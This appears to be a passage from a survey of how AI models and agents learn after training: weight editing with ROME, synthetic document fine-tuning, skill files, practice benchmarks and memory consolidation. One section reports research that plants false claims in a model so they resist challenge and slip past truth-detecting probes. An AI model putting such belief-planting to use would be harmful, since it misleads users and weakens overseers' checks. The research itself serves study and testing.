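Researchers have also tried to change a single fact inside a model's weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

They ran the model three times on each of 1,000 statements. In the first run, it completed the statement normally. In the second, they added random noise to the words naming the subject, which usually made the answer wrong. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its value from the first run. If restoring a state brought back the right answer, that state probably carried the fact. The most informative states were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. There, most of the effect came from the feed-forward modules,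 the parts of each layer that process one token at a time.

Meng and colleagues then treated a matrix W in one of these modules as a lookup table that turns a key (a vector representing the subject) into a value (a vector representing what the model recalls about it). Their method, ROME, moves the Space Needle to Paris in three steps:

1. Compute the key k\* by running the subject's name through the model after various random openings and averaging the results.
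2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", while penalising changes in how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix so that the key produces the new value:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C summarises the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text, and the update uses it to change the results for those keys as little as possible, which helps preserve other facts. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer for 99.8% of the edited statements.

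Such edits often failed to carry over to related facts. On the RippleEdits benchmark, ROME and two other editing methods averaged 38% to 66% accuracy, depending on the model, even though Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions the model could answer beforehand. Stating the new fact in the prompt scored 29 points higher than ROME on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA. Logical inferences were hardest for popular subjects, which have more connections to other facts. With the model GPT-J, ROME scored 5.5% on these inferences for popular subjects and 53.8% for randomly chosen ones.

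In a sample of LLaMA's errors after ROME edits, the model gave the original answer only about a fifth of the time; otherwise it declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer. An edited bookkeeping model might state the new rate correctly, then use the old 20% or an invented figure when working out a quarterly reserve. ROME's format also pairs a subject with one answer and has no place for a starting date, so even a successful edit could make the model wrongly apply 22% to March invoices.

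### Training on synthetic documents

A fact learned in pretraining usually appears in many texts, which use it in different ways. Synthetic document fine-tuning imitates this by generating thousands of documents that treat a new claim as true and training the model on them.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a claim takes hold this way, using 24 false claims. Some were plausible, such as that a golfer had turned down a move to a rival tour, and others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, the researchers described a world in which it was true, and a language model then wrote about 40,000 documents set in that world, such as articles and textbook passages, each about 500 tokens long. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, using LoRA. They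 compared the result with the most convincing of 20 written prompts and with AlphaEdit, a newer weight-editing method.

They looked at three signs of what they call belief depth:

- **Generality.** A model trained to hold that cakes bake at 450°F should use that figure when it writes software for an oven or estimates a bakery's maintenance costs.
- **Robustness.** The model should keep to the claim when a prompt warns that its training included something false, or when a second model argues against it over four turns.
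- **Internal representation.** The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones. They then checked which group the new claim fell into.

Prompting and training on synthetic documents both led models to use planted claims in related tasks, while AlphaEdit mostly failed to. When challenged, the prompted models often abandoned the claims, but the models trained on documents usually kept them. Longer reasoning made little difference. The absurd claims remained fragile. In a stricter test with a smaller model, probes built to detect the planted claims missed every false event dated after the model's original training cutoff and three of the five dated before it.

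Training on paraphrases of one description was enough for direct questions but worked much less well than varied documents for indirect ones, so repeating "the rate is 22%" would probably not teach a model to recalculate the reserve. The documents would have to include worked invoices, reminders and price lists, and some would have to show March invoices at 20%. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a new claim displaced an old one, but not whether a model could keep both and apply each to the right period.

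Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim with one model and $16 with a cheaper one, excluding training. Models also tended to mention the planted claim in unrelated conversations, though the web pages and a special marker at the start of each document reduced this. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that models trained on one claim also became worse at telling real things from invented ones.

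Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid a separate training run for each claim. They trained one model on documents about up to 10,000 facts, placing each fact in a marked part of the prompt, and then gave it facts it had never seen. On simple questions, the share of answers that used the new fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. The method worked least well for events after the model's training data ended, a category that includes a new tax rate, because the model tended to attribute them to the prompt. This is a failure for safety tests that need a model to accept a false premise, but an advantage for bookkeeping, since the manager may want to know where the assistant got the rate.

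### Which jobs workarounds already do

Workarounds already add facts well. LongMemEval and LoCoMo test memory of long conversations, and LongMemEval also includes questions about facts that changed in a later session. In 2026, Zhu and Wu reported that their system scored 95.60% on LongMemEval and 93.60% on LoCoMo, about a point above the best earlier results. Scores varied by only 3.4 points across the eight language models used to answer the questions. These are the developers' own figures, and the overall LongMemEval score combines questions about updates with plain recall, so it doesn't measure updating separately.

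Replacement works well under simpler conditions. MemoryAgentBench gives a system a numbered list of facts in which later entries overrule earlier ones. The lists range from 455 to 18,332 facts, according to *MoM* (2026), and more than half of the subjects change at least once. Zhou and colleagues tested the shortest list with a real language model answering and found that append-only memory got 58.3% of single-fact questions right. Keeping only the newest value got 89.0%, the same as TEPA. Each change in the test is explicit and numbered, unlike a change mentioned in a manager's passing remark. On the longest list, TEPA got nothing right, while append-only memory got 35.0%.

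Systems are weakest at drawing consequences from the facts they store. No method that Zhou and colleagues reported scored above 8% on questions that required combining several facts from the short list. Models did much better on RippleEdits when the changed fact was already in the prompt, so much of the difficulty probably lies in finding the right facts. An assistant asked how much to set aside for the quarter has to recognise that the tax rate matters, find the current rate and split the invoices at 1 April. A search for "quarterly reserve" may not bring up the note about the rate.

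## Do AI agents improve with practice?

A bookkeeping assistant can know the current tax rate and still be slow and careless at closing the accounts. Getting better at closing them is skill acquisition, which psychologists have measured in people for more than a century. Their results offer a standard for judging agents.

### How people improve

In the 1960s the psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner described three stages of learning a skill. A beginner in the cognitive stage has to work out what to do, often by repeating the instructions silently. In the associative stage the learner begins to connect the steps and makes fewer errors. In the autonomous stage the task needs so little attention that the person can do something else at the same time, such as talk to a passenger while driving.

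John Anderson proposed in 1982 that practice changes the form of a learner's knowledge. The learner starts with facts about the task, such as a written procedure, and interprets them step by step. Practice turns these facts into rules that apply directly when their condition is met ("if the invoice is in dollars, convert it"), so the learner no longer has to keep the instructions in mind.

Gordon Logan's instance theory of 1988 gives a different explanation, in which practice replaces reasoning with recall. Each time people work out an answer, they store a memory of it. The next time, reasoning and recall race each other, and the faster one determines the response. As memories accumulate, one is more likely to come to mind quickly. For example, people asked whether "A + 2 = C" is correct count through the alphabet at first and later remember the answer. On this theory, people get faster at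 the items they have practised but still have to count for new ones.

Researchers often describe the improvement with the power law of practice:

T = A + B × N⁻ᵃ

T is the time the Nth attempt takes, A is the time that no amount of practice removes, B is the time that practice can reduce, and a is the rate of learning. Suppose a clerk needs 100 minutes to reconcile a bank account for the first time, with A = 0, B = 100 and a = 0.3. The 10th attempt takes about 50 minutes and the 100th about 25. The first nine repetitions shorten the task by about 50 minutes, and the next 90 shorten it by only about 25 more.

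Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued in 2000 that an exponential curve, T = A + B × e⁻ᶜᴺ, fits individual learners better than a power curve. Each attempt on an exponential curve removes the same fraction of the time that practice can still save, whereas on the power curve this fraction shrinks, from about 3% at the clerk's 10th attempt to 0.3% at the 100th. They suggested that the power law comes largely from averaging. Fast learners make their gains early and slow learners keep improving, so the group's average has a steep start and a long tail even if no one person's curve does.

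### What would show practice in an agent

An agent improves with practice if experience leads it to make fewer errors, take fewer steps or cost less on new tasks of the same kind. The tasks have to be new because an agent can complete an old one by copying its saved answer.

The test also needs a control, meaning the same model and harness working on the same tasks with its saved state wiped before each one. Without this control, a rising score may only mean that the later tasks were easier. If S is the success rate on the Nth task, the effect of practice is

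gain(N) = S with saved state − S with wiped state

If an agent learned the way the clerk did, this gain would grow with N. The same subtraction works for steps and cost, and an agent can do better on one measure and worse on another.

### How skill libraries work

An agent with a frozen model has to save what it learns from practice in files. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, made this approach popular. *SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Voyager as combining a program that kept setting new goals, feedback from running its own code, and a growing library of skills, each a single program function.

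Newer agents usually store a skill as a folder. A main file gives the skill's name, a short description of when to use it, and instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also hold scripts, examples and reference documents. The agent or its harness uses the description to decide whether a skill fits the task, then loads the instructions into the context.

*Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a system that writes and revises such folders itself:

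1. A router picks a skill for the task. If none fits, the system can write a new one.
2. The frozen model carries out the task using the skill's instructions and code.
3. A judge marks the answer right or wrong, and the system updates the skill's success rate, which is its successes divided by its total uses.
4. After a failure, a language model reads the record of the attempt and picks the skill most responsible for the error.
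5. The system rewrites that skill's files. If the success rate has fallen below a threshold after enough uses, it redesigns the skill or creates a new one.
6. It runs the changed skill on a test case and restores the old version if the test fails.

The developers trained the router to predict whether a skill will succeed, since a skill can be worded like a task and still be useless for it. They report gains over a static baseline of 13.7 percentage points on GAIA, a test of everyday research tasks, and 20.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Skills carried over best when the library covered the same subjects as the test. The system learns from feedback on whether each answer was right, which a clerk rarely gets.

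Liu and colleagues' system SimSkill practises without an answer key. It works with a traffic simulator, where it is easier to run a proposed simulation and check its output than to design one. One agent proposes tasks, another attempts them and a third checks the evidence. In about 80 hours the system produced 150 skills and 153 pages of notes. On two sets of 40 new tasks, these skills and notes raised success by up to 25 points, but they did not help every model and did not always cut costs.

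A skill can also help an agent finish in fewer steps. *EconSkills* (2026) tested agents that look up economic data on live websites, running each of 100 new task variants three times. Supplying the matching skill raised the success rate from 41.0% to 49.3% and cut the average number of steps from 19.83 to 15.67. It turned 46 failures into successes and 21 successes into failures.

### Skill files that fail or do harm

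In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the gain comes from the experience or from how the agent stores it. They tested OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI on three sets of practical computer tasks, giving the agents either no prior experience, cleaned-up notes of earlier attempts, or a skill file that a model had distilled from the same attempts. Across 528 matched comparisons, agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with skill files, 59.1% with no prior experience and 55.9% with notes. On average, skill files helped only slightly and notes hurt, partly because agents with notes ran out of time more often.

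The average combines very different results from successful and failed attempts. Skill files built from five successful attempts raised scores by 11 to 29 points compared with no experience, across all six combinations of agent and test. Files built from five failed attempts lowered scores by 2 to 11 points, also in all six. The test tasks matched the ones used to build the files, so these gains may overstate how much a skill file helps with new work.

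The distilling model also needed information about which attempts had succeeded. In one setting with three successes and two failures, Gemini CLI scored 74.62% with a skill from a model that was given the outcomes, 40.00% with one from a model that wasn't, and 50.00% with no skill. An assistant that can't check whether last month's closing was correct may therefore save a bad procedure.

Jiang and colleagues then examined how the skill files changed what agents did. An LLM judge attributed the effect to a usable procedure, such as an order of steps or a set of checks, in 65.7% of the skill-file runs and to new factual knowledge in only 4.5%. Failures in setting up the software environment fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%, while errors in the underlying algorithm fell only slightly, from 8.3% to 7.4%. In 10.0% of runs the agent misapplied the skill or ignored it.

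Skills that look relevant can still cause failure. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran one agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, on the same tasks with different skills or none. They looked for tasks that the agent failed with one skill but passed with another or without any. They also looked for tasks that it passed both times but with more tokens and more time when using the skill, at least one of which more than doubled. After removing duplicates and doubtful cases and reading the records, they confirmed 307 cases, 125 of failure and 182 of higher token and time use.

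Only two of the 125 failures came from a skill that didn't apply to the task. In 86, the skill was on topic, but the agent got a required part of the work wrong, left it out or never finished. One agent had to calculate net exports as a percentage of GDP but, influenced by a skill, left the figure as a plain ratio, so every value was 100 times too small. Another copied the settings from a skill's example and left out one that the task required. Both agents treated general guidance as if it described the specific task.

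Of the 182 cost increases, 114 came from unnecessary work, most often repeated testing and checking after the main job was done. Another 43 came from the length of the skill's text, which the model must reprocess at every call.

These counts don't give a failure rate, because Dong and colleagues collected cases of harm. Only 38 of the 125 failures come from comparing results with and without a skill. In the other 87, one skill did worse than another, and the agent might have failed without any skill too. For how often skills cause harm, Dong and colleagues cite SkillsBench, an earlier benchmark on which expert-written skills helped on average but lowered the pass rate on 16 of 84 tasks.

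Whether a skill helps also depends on the model using it. In *Skill Transfer* (2026), a skill written for a strong model lowered a weaker model's score on a spreadsheet test from 48.0% to 39.5%, apparently because the skill left out steps that the strong model took without instruction. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), a study of 138,133 publicly shared skill files, reports vague descriptions, bloated instructions, unsafe commands and file paths that exist only on the writer's computer.

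### The Continual Learning Exam

*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, is the largest of these attempts to measure improvement on professional work. More than 50 experts wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 occupational roles. Each task is a ladder of five assignments, for a total of 600 levels. In one ladder, a chip team uses an outdated processor design. The agent first lists the bug fixes that affect the design, then diagnoses one bug, adapts and tests the fixes, reviews the patched design for security, and writes a notice for customers about chips already sold.

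An agent must pass each level to unlock the next. A separate AI agent grades the work against a checklist that averages 27 items, and the work must satisfy every item to pass. Each system goes through all 120 ladders in the same order. Its weights are frozen, but it keeps whatever its harness saves from one ladder to the next.

The CLE Team tested 17 configurations, combining four harnesses with 11 models, and ran each one through the benchmark twice. In the first run the agent had one submission per level. In the second, a failed submission brought feedback naming the part of the checklist where the problem lay, and the agent could revise its work once. The completion rate is the share of all 600 levels passed. These are some of the results:

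| Harness and model | One submission | Feedback and one revision | All five levels passed, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 42.17% | 47.67% | 23.33% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.00% | 40.17% | 19.17% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.83% | 33.17% | 17.50% |
| Hermes-Agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.83% | 27.33% | 13.33% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.33% | 10.00% | 3.33% |

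The best system completed 47.67% of the levels and all five levels of 28 ladders. Feedback and revision raised completion for 16 of the 17 configurations, with a median gain of 5.3 points. In the second run, the median configuration passed the first level of 62.5% of ladders and the fifth level of 8.33%.

These scores show how hard the work is, but they are little evidence of learning. An agent that fails a level goes no further, and the levels above it count as failed too. Suppose an agent learns nothing and has a 76% chance of passing any level it reaches. On average it passes 0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + 0.76⁴ + 0.76⁵ = 2.36 of the five levels, or 47%. It passes all five about a quarter of the time. An agent that cannot learn could therefore have produced nearly the same headline figures as the best system.

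The later levels also have longer checklists, averaging 37 items at the fifth level and 19 at the first. An agent that gets each item right 98% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 68% of the 19-item lists but only 47% of the 37-item lists. So an agent could improve while its pass rate falls. Grading also adds some noise, because the grader disagreed with human judges on about 3% of items in a validation sample, and one item marked wrong can fail a submission.

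In the second run, the median configuration passed the second level 55% of the time on ladders where it had passed the first, and the fifth level 80% of the time on ladders where it had passed the fourth. This rise could partly reflect learning, but the figures can't show how much. The CLE Team warns against reading it as evidence that later levels are easier. They attribute it both to the experience the agent brings with it and to selection, since the ladders still running at later levels are the ones the agent found manageable from the start.

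The gain from feedback is ambiguous for a similar reason. An agent can use feedback to fix one answer without learning anything that helps with later tasks. In the benchmark, a successful revision also unlocks further levels, so one correction can add several passes even if the agent saved no lesson. Some of the differences may also be due to chance. Both DeepSeek configurations passed one fewer first level in the run that allowed a revision, though an extra attempt should not hurt unless the agent saved something misleading.

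The harness made a large difference. With the same six models, Hermes-Agent averaged 28.17% in the second run and OpenClaw averaged 16.75%. Hermes-Agent may retain experience better, or it may just be better at running tools and managing files.

A wiped control, which returns the harness to its initial state before each ladder and keeps everything else the same, would help answer these questions. The CLE Team describes this control but reports no results from it. It would not test learning within a ladder, but the benchmark's design makes such a test possible, because an agent can start at any level with the necessary files from earlier levels supplied. Researchers could compare an agent that had worked through levels 1 and 2 with one that received only the finished files. Any advantage the first agent had at level 3 would come from the experience of doing the work.

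### A test with a control

*Holding a Steady Course* (Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2026) includes a control without saved knowledge and uses SkillFlow, a benchmark of 166 tasks in 20 families. The tasks in each family are related and get progressively harder, and the agent attempts each one once. The paper's system, KEEL, reviews the automatic check results after each task. It writes skills from what worked and lessons from what failed, then confirms, replaces or retires individual claims in the skills as later tasks support or contradict them.

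On the first task of each family, before there was anything to reuse, KEEL scored the same as SkillFlow's own method of writing skills. At every later position, it scored higher than both that method and the control. Over positions 2 to 8, it beat the control by an average of 11.9 points. Since the control was given the same tasks in the same order, task difficulty can't explain the difference.

This is good evidence that saved experience can help with new tasks of the same kind. However, the advantage appeared after a single task, and an average over later positions doesn't show whether it kept growing. KEEL also gives the agent a list of requirements extracted from each task's instructions, so part of the advantage may not come from experience. The tie on the first task suggests that the list adds little, though it could matter more on the harder tasks that follow.

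The benefit varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6's score on the whole benchmark rose from 44.0% to 65.7%, while GPT-5.4 gained only 4.2 points. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 37.3% to 28.9%. Fan and colleagues suggest that weaker models may have trouble interpreting the additional material. KEEL also has the model analyse its own failures, so a weak model may save poor lessons.

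Practice made the work more expensive. With Opus 4.6, KEEL raised the average cost per task from $0.19 to $0.80, and the cost per solved task from about $0.43 to about $1.22. Part of the increase came from writing and checking the skills, a cost spread over only about eight tasks per family. A firm with hundreds of similar tasks might do better, but Fan and colleagues did not test that.

### Does any agent become automatic?

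Automatization means that a task comes to need less deliberate reasoning. An agent that showed it would produce less reasoning, take fewer steps and cost less as it repeated a kind of task, without losing accuracy. The drop from 19.83 to 15.67 steps in *EconSkills* is consistent with this. But it comes from comparing runs with and without a skill that the researchers chose, so it doesn't show an agent becoming more fluent with repetition. Costs rose with KEEL, varied with SimSkill and more than doubled in many of the cases that Dong and colleagues collected.

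Agents that use skill files are unlikely to improve smoothly with practice. The model has to reread the instructions each time, so the hundredth use takes about as much computation as the second. Improvement comes in steps, when something rewrites the file, and Fan and colleagues cite evidence that repeated updating can corrupt useful knowledge. In Anderson's terms, the agent keeps following written instructions and never turns them into rules that act directly. *Memento-Skills* compares its revised skills to muscle memory, although the model still has to read them.

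Scripts come closer because they run without any reasoning from the model, but the model still has to decide when to use them and whether to trust the output. Liu and colleagues deliberately divide the work this way, using code for operations that must run identically each time and the model for everything that needs judgement.

According to Logan's theory, people recall faster as they store more instances, but a larger skill library makes it harder for an agent to pick the right skill. When Jiang and colleagues increased a library from 5 skills to 100, the share of right skills among those the agents used fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. The agents' success rate did not fall, going from 36.4% to 39.3%, so they apparently managed with related skills or without much help from the library.

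None of these experiments follows one agent's reasoning through a long series of similar jobs, so they can't rule out automatization. *Continual Learning Exam* comes closest in length, but it reports total tokens and cost for each run, which depend on both how many levels the agent reached and how much effort each level took. On the evidence so far, an assistant can follow a better closing procedure in December than in January and still have to reason through it each time. Training a practised skill into the weights might remove that need, but it could damage other abilities.

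## Can AI systems turn many experiences into reliable general lessons?

The clerk's conclusion that one supplier's invoices are usually wrong is an example of consolidation. The best-known theory of how the brain forms such general lessons helps explain why AI agents often get them wrong.

### Two learners and replay

James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed complementary learning systems theory in 1995 to explain why the brain pairs a fast learner, the hippocampus, with a slow one, the cortex. The hippocampus keeps each episode separate from similar ones. The cortex changes its connections only a little at a time, because large changes after each event would overwrite older knowledge. A brain with only the slow learner would barely register what happened this morning. Through replay, the hippocampus reactivates stored episodes, for example during sleep, and the cortex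 learns from them mixed in with other experience.

A network with only two weights shows why the mixing matters. Suppose it predicts the number of errors in an invoice as a + b·x, where x is 1 for one particular supplier and 0 for all others. No supplier has made mistakes so far, so both weights are 0. Then the particular supplier starts sending invoices with one error each. If the network trains only on these, its training error is

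(a + b − 1)²

Each update raises a and b by the same amount, because the formula depends only on their sum. Training ends at a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. The network is now right about this supplier, but it also predicts half an error on everyone else's invoices. Mixing in the older, correct invoices changes the training error to

(a + b − 1)² + a²

which is 0 only when a = 0 and b = 1. The old invoices push a back down, so the new lesson ends up in the weight that concerns this supplier alone.

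Machine-learning researchers have long used replay, which means training a model again on data from past tasks. According to *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026), they have used this data almost entirely to prevent forgetting, and rarely to speed up learning on new tasks. Replay changes the model's weights, so agents with frozen models usually consolidate their experiences into text instead.

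### How an agent consolidates in text

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The agent finishes a task, and the harness keeps a record of what it did, called a trajectory.
2. A language model reads the trajectory, along with the outcome if it is available, and writes a short lesson.
3. The model compares this lesson with those already in the memory store, then adds, merges, rewrites or deletes entries.
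4. On a later task, the harness copies some or all of the lessons into the context.

Systems differ mainly in the third step. Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of characters in a small town, periodically combined important memories into higher-level reflections and stored them alongside the originals. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes two later designs. In ExpeL, a model votes lessons up or down, and the system removes any whose count reaches zero. ACE makes small additions to a playbook instead of rewriting all of it, because repeated full rewrites tend to make the text too short to be useful.

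In replay, the cortex learns from the episodes themselves, but in step 3 the language model often sees only the earlier lessons and the newest trajectory. If an earlier lesson left something out, the next merge can't restore it.

### Lessons that get worse with more experience

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested what happens when an agent repeats this procedure many times. Their clearest experiment used ARC-AGI-style puzzles, in which the solver must infer from examples how one coloured grid turns into another. GPT-5.4 solved 19 of these puzzles without any memory. The researchers then had it write lessons from the correct solutions to the same 19 puzzles, so errors in the source material could not explain a bad result.

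When the model consolidated all the solutions in one pass, it still solved 18 of the 19 puzzles. When it updated its lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 10 (52.6%) after ten rounds. The paper's abstract gives 54% as the model's failure rate, but the results show this is roughly the share it solved.

Repeating the experiment ten times produced a smaller gap. Accuracy on the 19 puzzles averaged 70.0% with one-pass lessons and 55.8% with streamed lessons, which are updated step by step. The starting figure of 100% was probably also too high. Zhang and colleagues extended the test to all 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory, and it averaged 58.5% on them without memory. That average would have been at least 79% if the model had solved the original 19 every time. Some of the 19 were therefore probably lucky successes, and accuracy on them would have dropped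 somewhat even without lessons.

The larger set gives better evidence. Accuracy was 55.1% after one round of streamed updates, which is within normal variation of the result without memory, but 38.5% after ten rounds. The number of puzzles that the model failed in all ten runs also rose, from 11 of 33 after the first round to 13 after the tenth. The researchers selected puzzles that the model could solve without memory, which slightly favours the no-memory condition, but this can't explain the fall in accuracy between the first and tenth rounds.

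The same pattern of early gains and later losses appeared elsewhere. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, a smaller model used Agent Workflow Memory, a method that extracts reusable procedures from past runs. Its success rate fell from 0.64 with lessons from 8 examples to 0.20 with lessons from 128, the same rate as without memory. This was partly because one stored procedure led the agent to keep clicking to the next page of results when it should have bought something. Deleting that procedure raised the success rate. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined.

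The researchers ruled out context length as the cause, because padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens with unrelated puzzles lowered accuracy by less than 4 points.

### Keeping the records instead

Zhang and colleagues also tested agents that kept a separate entry for each past run and never combined entries into general lessons. On most benchmarks these entries were summaries, so this control still involved some compression.

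In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 51.6% of tasks without memory and 91.1% with all the separate records, averaged over four repeats. With three methods that write general lessons, it succeeded on 75.3%, 69.1% and 57.1%. The results were closer in AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated apps. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with ACE and at most 70% with records. Separate records were therefore a strong alternative to general lessons, but not always the better one.

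On a stream of 400 ARC-style puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 38.6% without memory, 76.6% with past solutions kept as code, and 43.2% with lessons that it rewrote after every puzzle. The researchers then restricted what the model could do at each update, to find out which part caused the damage:

- When it could add lessons but not change old ones, accuracy was 50.0%.
- When it could add and delete lessons but not edit them, accuracy was 64.0%.
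- When it could only add lessons and could not see the old ones while writing, accuracy was 70.0%.

Repeated runs of the same setup often varied by 3 to 7 points, so differences of a few points mean little. But the larger gaps suggest that a lesson does the most harm when it influences the next one. The last variant came very close to the 70.4% that the model scored with past solutions kept in ordinary language, so a lesson that the model writes once and never revises may lose little.

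That variant is impractical because a model that can't see its old lessons will write them again. In a test with batches of eight puzzles, the store grew to almost five times as many entries and eventually overflowed the context window. Waiting for more evidence was more practical. When the model wrote lessons from 32 puzzles at a time instead of one, final accuracy rose from 43.2% to 59.0%.

Stronger models did not avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave four of them full control over their own notes in a coding agent and tested them on 50 puzzles as they worked through the stream:

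| Model | No memory | Highest score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Zhang and colleagues write that every model fell to its no-memory level or below, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above its own. Measuring from the highest score exaggerates the decline, because the best of several noisy scores is partly due to luck. GPT-5.5's highest score was only one puzzle better than its score without memory. It is fairer to compare the first and last columns, where one model gained, one stayed level and two lost 10 points each.

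### How a lesson loses its conditions

Zhang and colleagues identify three causes. One is misgrouping, in which the model combines experiences that don't belong together. GPT-5.4 regularly merged different puzzle types into one lesson when it had to write lessons from every batch of eight puzzles. When it could choose what to keep, it eventually stored examples of all six types, though this took 568 puzzles.

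Another cause is that rewriting removes the conditions under which a lesson holds. Zhang gives examples in *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, a web summary of the study. One lesson was to use a lighter, fire or an oven for tasks that change a substance's state, although many of those tasks require cooling. Another began as advice about finding the largest object in a grid. After 50 rewrites, it had become advice to find the object with the highest value of some numeric attribute, without specifying size.

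The third cause is overfitting, in which the model writes a lesson that fits the examples too closely. After the researchers repeatedly gave it puzzles of one type, it could still solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

The supplier example shows how a sensible lesson can go wrong in this way. Suppose a bookkeeping assistant has checked twelve invoices from a packaging supplier. In eight of them, the supplier had split the order into two shipments and wrongly charged for freight twice. The other four covered single shipments and were correct. By comparing the two groups, the assistant can write a good lesson: "When the packaging supplier splits an order, check whether it charged freight twice."

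Later, a furniture supplier gets a total wrong, and the assistant merges the two lessons into "Suppliers often make mistakes in freight charges and totals." After another merge, the lesson becomes "Supplier invoices often contain errors, so verify the amounts." Each version is reasonable and shorter than the previous one, but the final one omits the packaging supplier, the split order and the double charge. The assistant may now delay payment to reliable suppliers. It may also approve the packaging supplier's next split order, because each freight charge looks correct on its own.

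The two-weight network made the same mistake when it trained only on the new invoices, and a lesson about one supplier spread to all of them. Replay corrected the network because each wrong prediction on an old invoice added to the training error. A language model has no such correction when it merges two lessons, since it can write a fluent sentence without checking it against any earlier invoice. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found that mixing task types in a batch made the lessons worse, even though mixing old and new examples protects a neural network.

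### When general lessons help

Separate records work well on tasks similar to those that produced them, but less well on different ones. Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, gave an agent with a frozen model 200 practice tasks of one kind, then 200 of another. In ALFWorld, the first kind involved putting an object somewhere, and the second involved cleaning the object before putting it somewhere. One version of the agent stored complete trajectories, and another stored about three general tips from each run.

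Compared with practising only the second task, practising the first task beforehand lowered the record-keeping agent's success on the second by 9.5 points and raised the tip-keeping agent's by 6.5 points. The results were similar in BabyAI, a game set in a grid of rooms, where success fell by 7.5 points with records and rose by 9.0 with tips. The old ALFWorld records contained a complete procedure without the cleaning step, which could mislead the agent. Most of the harm occurred on tasks that the model could not solve without memory, where it relied most on the stored guidance.

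The gain from tips looks larger partly because tips started from a lower score. With practice on the cleaning tasks alone, the agent scored 80.5% with records and 65.5% with tips. With the earlier practice added, it scored 71.0% with records and 72.0% with tips. Records were therefore much better for repeated work of the same kind, but about equal to tips once the store also held experience of a different kind. The experiment used one model and two runs per condition, so small differences are uncertain.

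These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues. Hu and colleagues' agent drew each set of tips from a single run and added it to a growing store, so it did not rewrite old lessons hundreds of times. General advice can help with a new kind of task even if repeatedly merging that advice makes it worse.

Adding lessons without rewriting them can still cause a kind of forgetting. In one BabyAI test, Hu and colleagues stored each tip separately, which gave their largest gain on the second task (15 points) but lowered success on the first by 10 points. The store had filled with nearly identical tips about searching for objects, and the harness retrieved these instead of the older tips, which were still stored but rarely reached the agent. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026), a comparison of memory methods, also reports that forgetting generally increased as the sequence of tasks grew.

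### Designs that keep the evidence

*Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from Hippocam, an agent that consolidates its experience selectively. When Hippocam finishes part of a task, it replaces the detailed messages in its context with a summary of the results and lessons. Later it combines older summaries with newer ones, so experience it doesn't use gradually loses detail. The original messages remain stored, and the agent can open a summary to read them. If it uses an old lesson in new work, the next summary includes the outcome, which can confirm or correct the lesson.

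With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Hippocam raised success in ALFWorld from 78.4% to 97.8%, level with ACE. In ScienceWorld it raised average progress from 66.9% to 81.9%, but ACE reached 91.9% and A-Mem, another memory system, 87.2%. ACE had done much worse in Zhang and colleagues' ALFWorld tests. A consolidation method's performance therefore seems to depend heavily on the model, the tasks and how researchers run it.

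Hippocam was better than ACE at applying lessons from household tasks to science experiments. The model averaged 48.8% on the science tasks without memory, 62.7% with ACE's lessons from the household tasks in ALFWorld, and 78.9% with Hippocam's.

Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of Hippocam to see which ones mattered. When the agent could no longer open its summaries, its accuracy on a difficult test of updated facts fell from 41.0% to 27.0%. When they removed the later rounds of summarising, its accuracy in choosing the right software tool fell from 78.7% to 65.7%. Repeated consolidation therefore helped in at least one setting where the agent could still consult the originals. The developers ran these tests themselves on a single model, and didn't include the 19 puzzles on which Zhang and colleagues found the sharpest losses.

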